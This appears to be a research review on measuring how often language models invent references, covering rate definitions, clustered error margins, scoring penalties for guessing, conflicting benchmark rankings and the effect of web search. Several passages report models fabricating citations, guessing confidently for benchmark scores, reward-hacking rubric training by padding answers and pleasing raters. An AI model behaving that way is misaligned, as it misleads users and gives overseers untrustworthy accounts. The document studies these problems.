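Of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent, 3.5% were dead and had no archived copy, and another 6.6% were dead but had one. If the archive had captured 80% of the real pages that are now dead, about 1.9% of the agent's links were invented. If it had captured 65%, almost none were. GPT-4.1 had 18 dead links and none had an archived copy, so the same adjustment doesn't lower its count. For all 18 pages to have been real, the archive would have had to miss every one, so the evidence that GPT-4.1 invented links is much stronger.

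Rao and colleagues argue that other errors lower the rate by more. They point to the links they excluded because of error 403, which made up between 6.6% and 17.0% of each model's links in one of their two tests. They opened 383 of these in a real browser and classified 99.7% as not dead. But if those pages exist, excluding them hides hardly any invented links and does not make the rate a lower bound.

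The browser check doesn't establish that the pages exist, either. Only 15.9% of them displayed real content, while 83.8% showed a paywall, a block on automated visitors or a similar barrier. A barrier shows only that the website works, because a site may display the same one for an address that never existed. Some of the excluded links could therefore be invented, which is a better argument for a lower bound than the one Rao and colleagues make.

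An invented link can also appear to work, because some sites return an ordinary page for any address. Conversely, the software counted failed connections as dead links, but in the browser check 34 of 65 such pages were online or merely blocked. The software that Rao and colleagues later released uses a stricter test. It labels a link "likely hallucinated" only if the link returns a "not found" error (404) and has no archived copy, and it labels most other failures unknown.

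Because the errors can go in both directions, the published rates are better read as estimates than as lower bounds. Evaluators could narrow the uncertainty by estimating c roughly from the share of working links in the same answers that have archived copies. However, pages that disappear may be less likely to have been archived than pages that survive.

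## How is a hallucination rate calculated, and should declining to answer count?

A hallucination rate depends on what the evaluator divides by. Suppose a model answers ten questions twice each, and every response makes two claims supported by five references in total. That gives 20 responses, 40 claims and 100 references. Eight of the references are fabricated. They appear in four responses, which cover three of the questions, and six claims cite at least one of them.

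| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per reference | 8 of 100 | 8% |
| Per claim | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| Per response | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Per question | 3 of 10 | 30% |

Someone who has to clean up a bibliography needs the hallucination rate per reference, while someone deciding whether a response is safe to use unchecked needs the rate per response. The rate per response is higher because a single fabricated reference makes the whole response count as hallucinated.

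The gap between the rate per reference and the rate per document widens as documents get longer. In their audit of published papers, Xu and colleagues found 739 invalid references among about 2.2 million (0.03%), spread over 604 of the 56,381 papers (1.07%).

### From one reference to a list of 20

If 5% of a model's references are fabricated and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 references in a list are real is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. The other 64% of lists contain at least one fabrication.

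Independence means that one invented reference does not make the next more likely to be invented. This is unrealistic because a model's knowledge varies widely by topic. Suppose it fabricates 10% of references on half of all topics and none on the rest. The average rate is still 5%, but only 44% of lists of 20 now contain a fabrication. If every list were either entirely invented or entirely real, only 5% of lists would contain one. Evaluators who want a rate per response therefore have to count the responses that contain fabrications, because they cannot calculate it from the rate per reference.

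Errors also cluster in published work. If the 739 invalid references had been scattered at random, they would have appeared in about 734 different papers instead of 604. The 13 fabrications in İlter's corrected audit were also concentrated in a few surveys. This clustering may reflect authors' habits as well as models' knowledge, since an author who pastes in one unchecked reference may paste in several.

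### Error margins when errors cluster

Five references on one question tell an evaluator less about a model than five references on five questions. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of references per group, and ρ measures how similar results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of references by the design effect gives the number of independent references that would be equally informative. If ρ is 1, five references on the same question count as one independent reference.

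Zhao and colleagues allowed for clustering by resampling whole questions, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 144 questions at random from the 144 in the test, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every reference the model gave for each question drawn, and calculate the rate.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

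For Claude Sonnet's baseline, where 38.1% of references matched a real record, this gives a range of 33.5% to 42.6%. Treating the 720 references as independent would give about 34.6% to 41.6%. The difference implies a design effect of about 1.6 and a ρ of about 0.16, so the 720 references provide roughly as much information as 440 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which make the same correction with a formula.

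Resampling individual references does not help. Naser drew 10,000 resamples, but the published margins are almost exactly those for independent references. GPT-5-mini's rate of 11.4%, for example, has a range of 10.4% to 12.5%. Its 3,555 references cover 101 topics, about 35 each. If ρ were 0.16 here too, the margin would grow from about 1 percentage point to 2.7. GPT-5-mini would still be clearly ahead, but the order of the five models between 45% and 50% would be much less certain.

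Xu and colleagues report wider margins of error than they would get by treating every reference as independent. Their margins match a calculation that counts each readable response, with its 10 to 30 references, as a single observation. This accounts for clustering within a response, but not among the many responses that share a field. The omission matters only for generalizing beyond the 40 fields tested.

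All these corrections need enough groups. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, and Zhao and colleagues have only 24 questions per field. For small test sets, *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of model evaluation, favors a Bayesian model that estimates the clustering directly.

### Fewer, safer references

A model can lower its rate per reference by giving only the references it is surest of. Two of the models in Naser's study differ greatly in how many they gave:

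| | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| References given | 3,555 | 8,471 |
| Real | 3,149 | 6,023 |
| Hallucinated | 406 | 2,448 |
| Hallucination rate | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| Median citations of the real works | 1,036 | 668 |

GPT-5-mini has a much lower hallucination rate, but DeepSeek supplied nearly twice as many real references. DeepSeek offered 4,916 more references than GPT-5-mini in total, and in effect 42% of the extra ones were hallucinated. Whether the extra references are worth having depends on how easily the user can check them. GPT-5-mini also cited more famous works, which a researcher in the field is more likely to know already. Naser estimates that a typical paper in these fields has only 50 to 100 citations.

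A hallucination rate calculated per reference can hide a rise in the number of fabricated references when models cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), which presents a set of research-level mathematics problems, compares older and newer models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families, without internet access. The newer models cite far more references, and the number of fabricated references per response rose in all four pairs of models, even where the rate per reference did not.

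Evaluators have several ways to make the comparison fairer:

- **Fix the number of references.** Every model then has the same chance to fail, but a quota may itself cause some of the fabrication. Models can also fall slightly short of a quota, as Qwen did for Zhao and colleagues.
- **Check a fixed number of claims per response**, as Fan and colleagues do in HalluHard. Long responses then carry no extra weight, but many of their errors go unseen. If 5 of a response's 50 claims are bad, a random check of five will miss them all 58% of the time.
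- **Report recall**, the share of the works a good answer should cite that the response does cite. This exposes a model that plays safe. However, someone has to decide which works belong on the list, and for an open question experts may disagree.

Training a model on recall can also encourage padding. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined grading checklists used in training and found that 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should include. Training on these checklists coincided with longer answers and more incorrect claims, though the study does not establish that the checklists caused either change. An evaluator who reports recall should therefore also report the number of fabricated references.

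### A widely quoted rate that leaves out correct answers

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It doesn't ask for references, but people often cite its results when discussing which model hallucinates least. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and drops questions that had become too easy.

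The test defines its hallucination rate as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Correct answers do not appear in the formula. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Two invented models, each answering 100 questions, show how far that can be from the chance of being misled:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 45 |
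| Wrong | 15 | 2 |
| Declined | 6 | 53 |
| Hallucination rate by this formula | 15 of 21, or 71% | 2 of 55, or 4% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 15% | 2% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 16% | 4% |

Model A answers 79 out of 100 questions correctly, but a reader who sees "71%" may think it is wrong most of the time. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Model A learned the answers to the six questions it declined, it would have 85 right and 15 wrong, and its hallucination rate would be 100%.

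The real results show the same split between accuracy and hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. Together, these figures imply that the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most of the questions, is close behind at 8%.

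The net score is the best summary of the three, because a model cannot do well on it by always guessing or always declining. It also shows how much models have improved since the test came out in November 2025, when the best model scored only slightly above zero. But it gives the harm of a wrong answer the same weight as the benefit of a right one, which is too lenient for questions about drug doses and perhaps too strict for trivia questions.

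### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology argue that models start guessing because of how they learn from text and keep guessing because of how developers score them (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, 2026).

Kalai and colleagues start their argument about learning with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn a celebrity's birthday from many mentions, but it cannot work out a stranger's. To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays mentioned in further text of the same kind would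 be new to the model.

At this stage, the model is learning to imitate text. If the text usually gives a date, so will the model, including for people it knows nothing about, and it will nearly always pick the wrong one. It should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability:

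error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts seen once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The second term is about half a percentage point for birthdays, and the third shrinks toward zero as N grows. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text. Later training can increase δ by teaching the model to decline, so the result does not mean that hallucination is inevitable.

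References fit this account less well than birthdays do. Kalai and colleagues point out that a publication usually appears in several places, such as an author's website, a CV and other papers' bibliographies, so few references should be one-off facts. Models often invent them anyway, and the researchers suggest this is because a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database would be. Other details, such as the page numbers of an obscure paper, may be more like birthdays.

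If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. This applies to references as well as to facts such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential benchmarks gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four other well-known tests give none.

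A comparison of two OpenAI models by Kalai and colleagues shows how this affects a ranking. They gave both models the 4,326 short questions in SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess because errors carried no penalty.

| | GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | o4-mini, scoring not stated | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
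| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so the original ranking had penalized it for declining to answer.

### Stating the penalty in the question

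Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" questions, which include the evaluator's scoring rule for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that is right with probability p earns p − L(1 − p) points on average by answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so the model should answer only when its confidence is above that level. The last two columns show the scores of the two invented models from the table above.

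| Penalty L | Answer only if more than this sure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79 | 45 |
| 1 | 50% | 64 | 43 |
| 3 | 75% | 34 | 39 |
| 9 | 90% | −56 | 27 |

Model A is better if you think the penalty for a wrong answer should be less than about 2.6 times the credit for a right one. Otherwise, Model B is better. In an actual open-rubric test, both models should change their behavior from row to row, guessing freely in the top rows and declining often in the bottom ones.

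The researchers tested whether this scoring would favor a simple way to reduce errors. A model answered each question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. The method lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models tested. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1, its score rose from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models' scores also rose.

The method also helped when the stated penalty was zero, but that result is less informative because the researchers changed the method for that case. Declining could earn no points there, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

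### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

The proposal assumes that a model can adjust to the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medical and science questions, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, while their error rates stayed above 10%.

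Kalai and colleagues did find that models declined more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose. The two studies' results may differ because of the questions they used, since models may be better at detecting gaps in their knowledge, such as an obscure date, than errors in their reasoning. But both studies found models far too confident when penalties were high, so a warning in the prompt is not enough.

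The proposal is mainly about what developers train models to do, so this does not defeat it. Mohamadi and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for it, because they changed the reward during training. On logic puzzles, a small model trained without a penalty for wrong answers gave them about 15% of the time. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model declined far more of the hard puzzles than the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined everything. When they trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, it responded only weakly. This is a problem for open rubrics, which require models to make that adjustment.

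Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt includes a scoring rule and keep guessing when it doesn't. They also acknowledge that right, wrong and declined are crude categories, with no place for hedged answers such as "I think it was 1987, but check".

Scoring is one of several proposed causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes research suggesting that models learn to please human raters, who prefer responses that agree with them. It also cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline when it is uncertain. This addresses the practical concern, but a model that declined often enough to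 avoid every hallucination might not be very useful.

### Declining when the question asks for references

A model asked for eight references can decline in part by giving only five. Most benchmarks have no good way to score this. A format check marks the short list as a failure, while a rate per reference gives a perfect score to a model that lists a single famous paper.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* scores whole responses. A response fails if at least one of its citations is fabricated or does not support its claim, and passes if it has no citations. The rationale is that declining is honest, especially since a third of the 900 questions have no correct citation. But the rule also passes responses that lack citations because the model failed to follow the instruction. The study estimates that, when asked for citations, models trained only to predict text failed 0.77% of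 the time, compared with 73.70% for models with further training. One of the text-prediction models included a citation in only 5.3% of its responses across the whole study. The study acknowledges that this model's failure rate is low partly because it seldom did the task.

The same study shows that models give fewer citations when the prompt allows it. When asked for at least two citations, models gave an average of 1.48 per response. When told that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, they averaged 0.46, and fabrication also fell sharply. The study also trained a scoring program on surface features of citations, without labels showing which ones were real. The program gave higher scores to responses with more citations, so an evaluator who only counted sources would reward padding.

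An open rubric could ask for up to eight references, giving one point for each real work, subtracting three for each fabricated one, and giving nothing for an empty place. A model should then include a reference only if it is more than 75% sure that the work exists. Five real references and three fabricated ones would score −4, five real ones alone would score 5, and a single famous paper would score 1. This rewards a model for listing the relevant works it knows and then stopping. The evaluator would still have to check relevance, or a model could score well by filling the list with famous papers on other subjects.

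The same arithmetic can rank GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek once a penalty for hallucinated references is set. Under Naser's strict matching rule, DeepSeek scores higher only if the penalty is less than 1.4 times the credit for a real reference. Under the looser rule, which also counts probable matches as real, DeepSeek has 4,060 more real references than GPT-5-mini and only 856 more hallucinated ones, so the break-even penalty rises to 4.7. With a penalty of 3, GPT-5-mini would win under the strict rule and DeepSeek under the looser one.

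## Why do benchmarks rank the same models differently?

Two large tests of invented references differ on which models are reliable. Xu and colleagues found that 50.29% of 331,809 references were invalid, with rates from 14.23% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.93% for Hunyuan A13B. Among the ten models Naser tested, rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Rank | Xu and colleagues | Invalid | Naser | Hallucinated |
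|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.23% | GPT-5-mini | 11.4% |
| 2 | GLM-4.5 | 21.25% | GPT-5-nano | 23.3% |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.84% | DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% |
| 4 | Qwen3-Max | 23.52% | Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% |
| 5 | Kimi K2 | 41.86% | GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% |
| 6 | Llama 4 Maverick | 45.84% | Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% |
| 7 | GPT-5 | 50.92% | Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% |
| 8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.47% | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% |
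| 9 | ERNIE 4.5 | 71.90% | Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% |
| 10 | UI-TARS 1.5 | 78.64% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% |
| 11 | Grok 4 Fast | 79.98% | | |
| 12 | Phi-4 | 87.47% | | |
| 13 | Hunyuan A13B | 94.93% | | |

Neither list compares the companies' best models. Xu and colleagues compared large general-purpose models with much smaller ones, including UI-TARS 1.5, which ByteDance built to operate computer screens. The model they call Grok 4 is the Fast version. Naser left out the largest models and those that specialize in step-by-step reasoning.

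An overall rate also hides differences between fields. The average share of invalid references ranged from 28.80% in computational linguistics to 80.19% in digital libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks third overall, but 97.2% of its references in digital libraries were invalid, compared with 93.0% of GPT-5's. In hardware architecture, DeepSeek's rate was 8.6% and Grok 4 Fast's was 99.2%. A benchmark that covered other fields could easily rank the models differently.

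### Two models in four studies

Only DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick appear in both tables. DeepSeek's rate is twice as high in Naser's study as in the other, while Llama's is about a quarter lower. This narrows the gap between them from about 32 percentage points in the other study to under 5 in Naser's. If one test were simply harder, both rates would have moved in the same direction, so something about the tests must have favored one model over the other.

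Two more studies help show which gap is unusual. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked models to supply it without web search. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was a suspected fabrication, so any real paper passed. The study called a reference verifiable if its title matched a real paper and its DOI or PubMed number led to that paper.

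*Citing Less Critically* (2026) had six models fill in missing citations in 63,944 passages, then matched the answers against Dimensions, a bibliographic index. The paper used DeepSeek V3.2, a slightly later version.

| Share of references or responses that failed the check | DeepSeek | Llama 4 Maverick | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, all requests | 14.2% | 45.8% | 31.6 |
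| Xu and colleagues, search and reasoning off | 14.7% | 44.2% | 29.5 |
| Naser, strict rule | 28.9% | 33.5% | 4.6 |
| Naser, looser rule | 14.0% | 11.8% | −2.2 |
| Topaz and colleagues, not verifiable | 54.6% | 63.5% | 8.9 |
| *Citing Less Critically*, not matched | 18.1% | 28.6% | 10.5 |

DeepSeek is ahead in every row except Naser's looser one, usually by a modest margin, so the 32-point gap is the outlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in two of these studies and ranks below the other two models both times, so the order of the three models varies less across benchmarks than the gaps between them.

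### Testing the possible causes

Unreadable outputs cannot explain the outlier. Xu and colleagues excluded them from their rates, but DeepSeek and Llama each returned about 97% of the 28,800 references requested. Even if every missing DeepSeek reference had been invalid and every missing Llama reference valid, the gap between the two models would still be almost 28 percentage points.

The exclusion matters more near the bottom of the ranking. UI-TARS returned only 11,090 readable references, of which about 2,370 were valid. It still ranks above Grok 4 Fast, which returned about 5,730 valid references, and Phi-4, which returned about 3,400.

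Half of the requests in that study had web search and step-by-step reasoning turned on. The gap between DeepSeek and Llama is almost as large without them, but GPT-5 would rank just ahead of Llama instead of behind it. With both settings off, 42.54% of GPT-5's references were invalid, compared with 58.97% with both on.

The effect of the access route is harder to assess. Xu and colleagues reached all their models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, and different providers may offer the same open model with different settings. Naser used each model's API. Neither study sent the same requests by both routes, so nobody knows whether the route changed the results.

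Differences in how many references the studies required probably matter little to how DeepSeek and Llama rank. Xu and colleagues required an exact number, while Naser set only a minimum. A cautious model could have lowered its rate of invented references in Naser's study by listing fewer papers, but the two models' totals were similar, with 8,471 for DeepSeek and 8,105 for Llama.

Naser's totals also include papers that the models picked from supplied lists, a task in which they rarely invent citations. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose about 10 papers from a list of 30, and at most 1.2% of any model's citations were to papers outside the list. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 0.36%, compared with 56.8% in Naser's study.

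Easy items like these narrow the gap between the models' rates. Suppose DeepSeek and Llama both picked five papers from each of Naser's 606 lists and the software confirmed every one. Their rates for references from memory would then be 45% and 53%, a gap of about 8 points. This adjustment is rough, and it cannot hold for every model because it would leave Claude Haiku 4.5 with more hallucinated references than references from memory. But it brings Naser's gap close to those in the two additional studies.

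The matching rule can change the ranking even when the models' answers stay the same. Under Naser's looser rule, Llama moves from fourth to second and Kimi K2.5 drops from sixth to last. The published figures show Llama replacing GPT-5-nano in the top three, although Naser says the top three stay the same. About 22% of Llama's references were near matches that only the looser rule accepts, compared with 15% of DeepSeek's.

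Xu and colleagues compare only titles, while Naser also gives credit for the correct authors and year. A model that gets titles slightly wrong but authors right would therefore do worse in the first study. Llama may be such a model, though neither study reports which details it got wrong.

Example papers in the prompts could also have widened the gap. Xu and colleagues named one in every prompt, while Naser named none when asking for references from memory. Xu and colleagues attribute Grok 4 Fast's 100% failure rate in the field of artificial intelligence to the model copying from these examples.

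Copying an example paper can also help a model. Some of the valid references that models repeated most often are narrow works, such as a paper on programming dataflow accelerators, a type of computer chip. These may be the example papers. An exact copy of an example counts as a valid reference, but a copy with a rearranged title counts as invalid. If Llama rearranged titles more often than DeepSeek, its rate of invalid references would rise. Xu and colleagues report manually checking for copying only in Grok's case.

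The choice of topics is another strong candidate explanation. All 40 fields in the study by Xu and colleagues belong to computer science, but only one of Naser's four does. DeepSeek may know the computing literature unusually well, which would fit its smaller lead in the biomedical test. Naser has released the data, so researchers could check this by comparing the two models on the AI topics alone.

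Chance may account for some of the small gap in Naser's results. The published margins of error, about 1 point, are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if references on the same topic were independent.

No study has varied these features one at a time. The most plausible explanation is that the topics, example papers and title rule widened the gap in one study, while the supplied lists narrowed it in the other.

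### Which errors count?

The order can also change within a single study. Topaz and colleagues checked every verifiable reference's journal, year and authors. Three strong models scored almost equally on the first measure but differed sharply on the others.

| Model | Verifiable, share of all responses | Authors right, share of verifiable references | Right in every field, share of all responses |
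|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

A benchmark that checked only titles and identifiers would rate these models equally. Across all 26 models, the journal and year were correct in more than 95% of verifiable references, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. Models typically named the correct first author and invented the coauthors, so a rule that compares only the first author would miss most of these errors.

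Rankings also depend on whether the fabrication rate includes requests the model declined. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a fabrication rate of 13.0% and rarely declined. Opus 4.8 therefore gives users fewer fabrications per request than Sonnet 4.5, but each reference it gives is more likely to be fabricated.

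Topaz and colleagues call their model comparisons descriptive because they did not test every model on the same passages or the same number of times. Small differences between models in this study are therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

### Do larger models fabricate less?

Within a model family, larger models usually have lower hallucination rates. In Naser's study, Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 33.5%, compared with 49.4% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5-mini's rate was 11.4%, compared with 23.3% for the smaller GPT-5-nano.

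Topaz and colleagues found that larger models gave a higher share of verifiable responses than smaller ones from the same developer, for every developer with models of different sizes in the test. Scout's share was 2.2%, compared with 36.5% for Maverick. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 13.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.6%. Alibaba's Qwen3 models rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) to 12.9% at 235 billion.

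This test is particularly hard for small models because it requires a working identifier, and a model may reproduce a title but not the digits of its DOI. Size may not be the only cause, since the larger models may also have been trained differently. But the gap between small and large models appears across several companies and two different tests, which makes it one of the firmer findings about model differences.

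GPT-5 seems to be an exception, but the figures come from different tests. In the test by Xu and colleagues, where GPT-5 had to fill a quota of references, 50.92% were invalid. The figure for GPT-5-mini in Naser's test was 11.4%, but that model may have taken most of its references from the supplied lists.

### Do newer models fabricate less?

Here the evidence is mixed. Naser compares two pairs of older and newer models from the same developer:

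| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

OpenAI's newer model did better and Anthropic's did worse under either rule, but the size of the change is much less certain. OpenAI's improvement is 34 points under the stricter rule and about 7 under the looser one, which suggests that much of it came from making fewer small errors in references to real papers.

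The supplied lists could shrink the improvement further. If both OpenAI models picked five papers from every list and the software confirmed them all, the hallucination rates for references from memory would be 74% for GPT-4o-mini and 77% for GPT-5-mini. This case is extreme because it would leave GPT-5-mini with less than one reference per request from memory. Measuring how much the model improved at recalling papers would require separate results for the two kinds of request.

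Naser offers three possible reasons for Haiku's decline. Anthropic may have trained the newer model to be cautious in a way that did not carry over to references, may have included less academic text in its training data, or may not have tested for this problem. The study contains no evidence to choose between them. The real works that Haiku 4.5 cited were also less famous, with a median of 362 citations compared with 743 for Haiku 3.5. A model that tries to name less famous papers is more likely to get them wrong.

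In the biomedical test, the five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models. They got every field right in 31.8% of responses, compared with 14.9% for the full set. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a newer release, because the full set includes very small models such as Ministral 3B, which fabricated 98.4% of its responses. Refusals also lower the newer group's fabrication rate, and Topaz and colleagues point out that newer models may have seen more of the relevant papers in training.

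How a developer trains a model to respond may matter as much as the model's knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* reported a fabrication rate of 4.8% for models trained only to predict text and 56.7% for versions of the same models that had received further training.

Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the models with further training but reduced it in the three original text-prediction models. The two effects differed by 47.8 points. Part of this difference came from a general demand for a longer answer, but 28.4 points were specific to citations after controlling for length. A fourth text-prediction model, added later, fabricated more when asked for citations, so the increase in the further-trained models is better supported than the decrease in the text-prediction models.

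These were open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may respond differently. But if the same request can affect related models so differently, a benchmark's wording can change how the models rank as well as their rates.

Training with search tools may have a similar effect. *ResearchMath-14K* suggests that newer models cite more because developers now reward them for finding and citing sources during training. When a test takes the search tool away, the models may keep citing and invent references they would otherwise have looked up. The paper presents this as a conjecture and does not test it.

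### Results for current models

As of early December 2026, searches by model name found no citation-specific results for Claude Fable 5 or later, GPT-6 or later, or Gemini 4. Such results could still be in a system card, a developer's report on a model's safety tests. The most recent models with published rates for references from memory include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from earlier generations.

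OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. It gives no separate figure for references. Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but this general claim does not show whether the newer model invents fewer papers. AA-Omniscience covers some of the current models, but it tests factual answers, not references.

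One of OpenAI's tests is relevant to the conjecture about search tools. The evaluators gave each model a task that would normally require a search, but disabled the search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. A model that admits it cannot search may also be less likely to invent sources, but OpenAI did not measure that.

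## Does web search solve the problem?

Web search makes invented references much rarer, but it does less to ensure that a source supports the claim attached to it.

With search, a model can copy a paper's details from a page instead of reconstructing them from memory. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describe the usual design, retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system retrieves documents that look relevant to the question and puts their text into the model's prompt. If someone asks when the US Supreme Court decided Brown v. Board of Education, the system looks up the case and the model only has to read the year from the retrieved text.

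Errors can still enter at several points. The model may not search at all. It may find the right paper but change a detail while writing the reference, or give a web address that was not among the search results. It may also cite a real source correctly but misreport its contents. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model gets every detail right in its reference to the paper behind SimpleQA, the short-question test, but says the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time.

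### HalluHard: better references, unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues built their benchmark, HalluHard, to catch errors like this one, which a lookup would miss. After the model being tested answers an opening question, a second model generates two follow-up questions based on the conversation, one at a time, for three turns in all. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

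For law, research and medicine, the researchers ran 100 conversations per model in each field and sampled five claims from each response, or up to 1,500 claims. Their automated judge works like this:

1. Extract the claims that come with a citation.
2. Search for evidence in up to five rounds, typically opening up to two web pages and one PDF in each.
3. Pick out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
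4. Have GPT-5-mini decide whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If it cannot decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either test. Coding answers rarely cite sources, so for those the judge looks for invented software packages and functions, and the rate is the share of responses that contain at least one.

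To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking just over 120 claims from ten research responses. They agreed on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the decisions about content. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions. SAFE, an older judge that reads only the short extracts in search results, scored 81.8% on content. The new judge is reliable on references and less so on content, but the sample is too small to measure its accuracy precisely.

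The table shows the hallucination rates for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without search.

| | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

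Search helped most in research and medicine. The small increases for GPT-5.2 in law and Opus in coding could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2's legal answers, step-by-step reasoning mattered more than search, cutting the rate from 46.4% to 33.5%.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Research questions | Reference wrong or nonexistent | Content unsupported | Content unsupported where the reference is correct |
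|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
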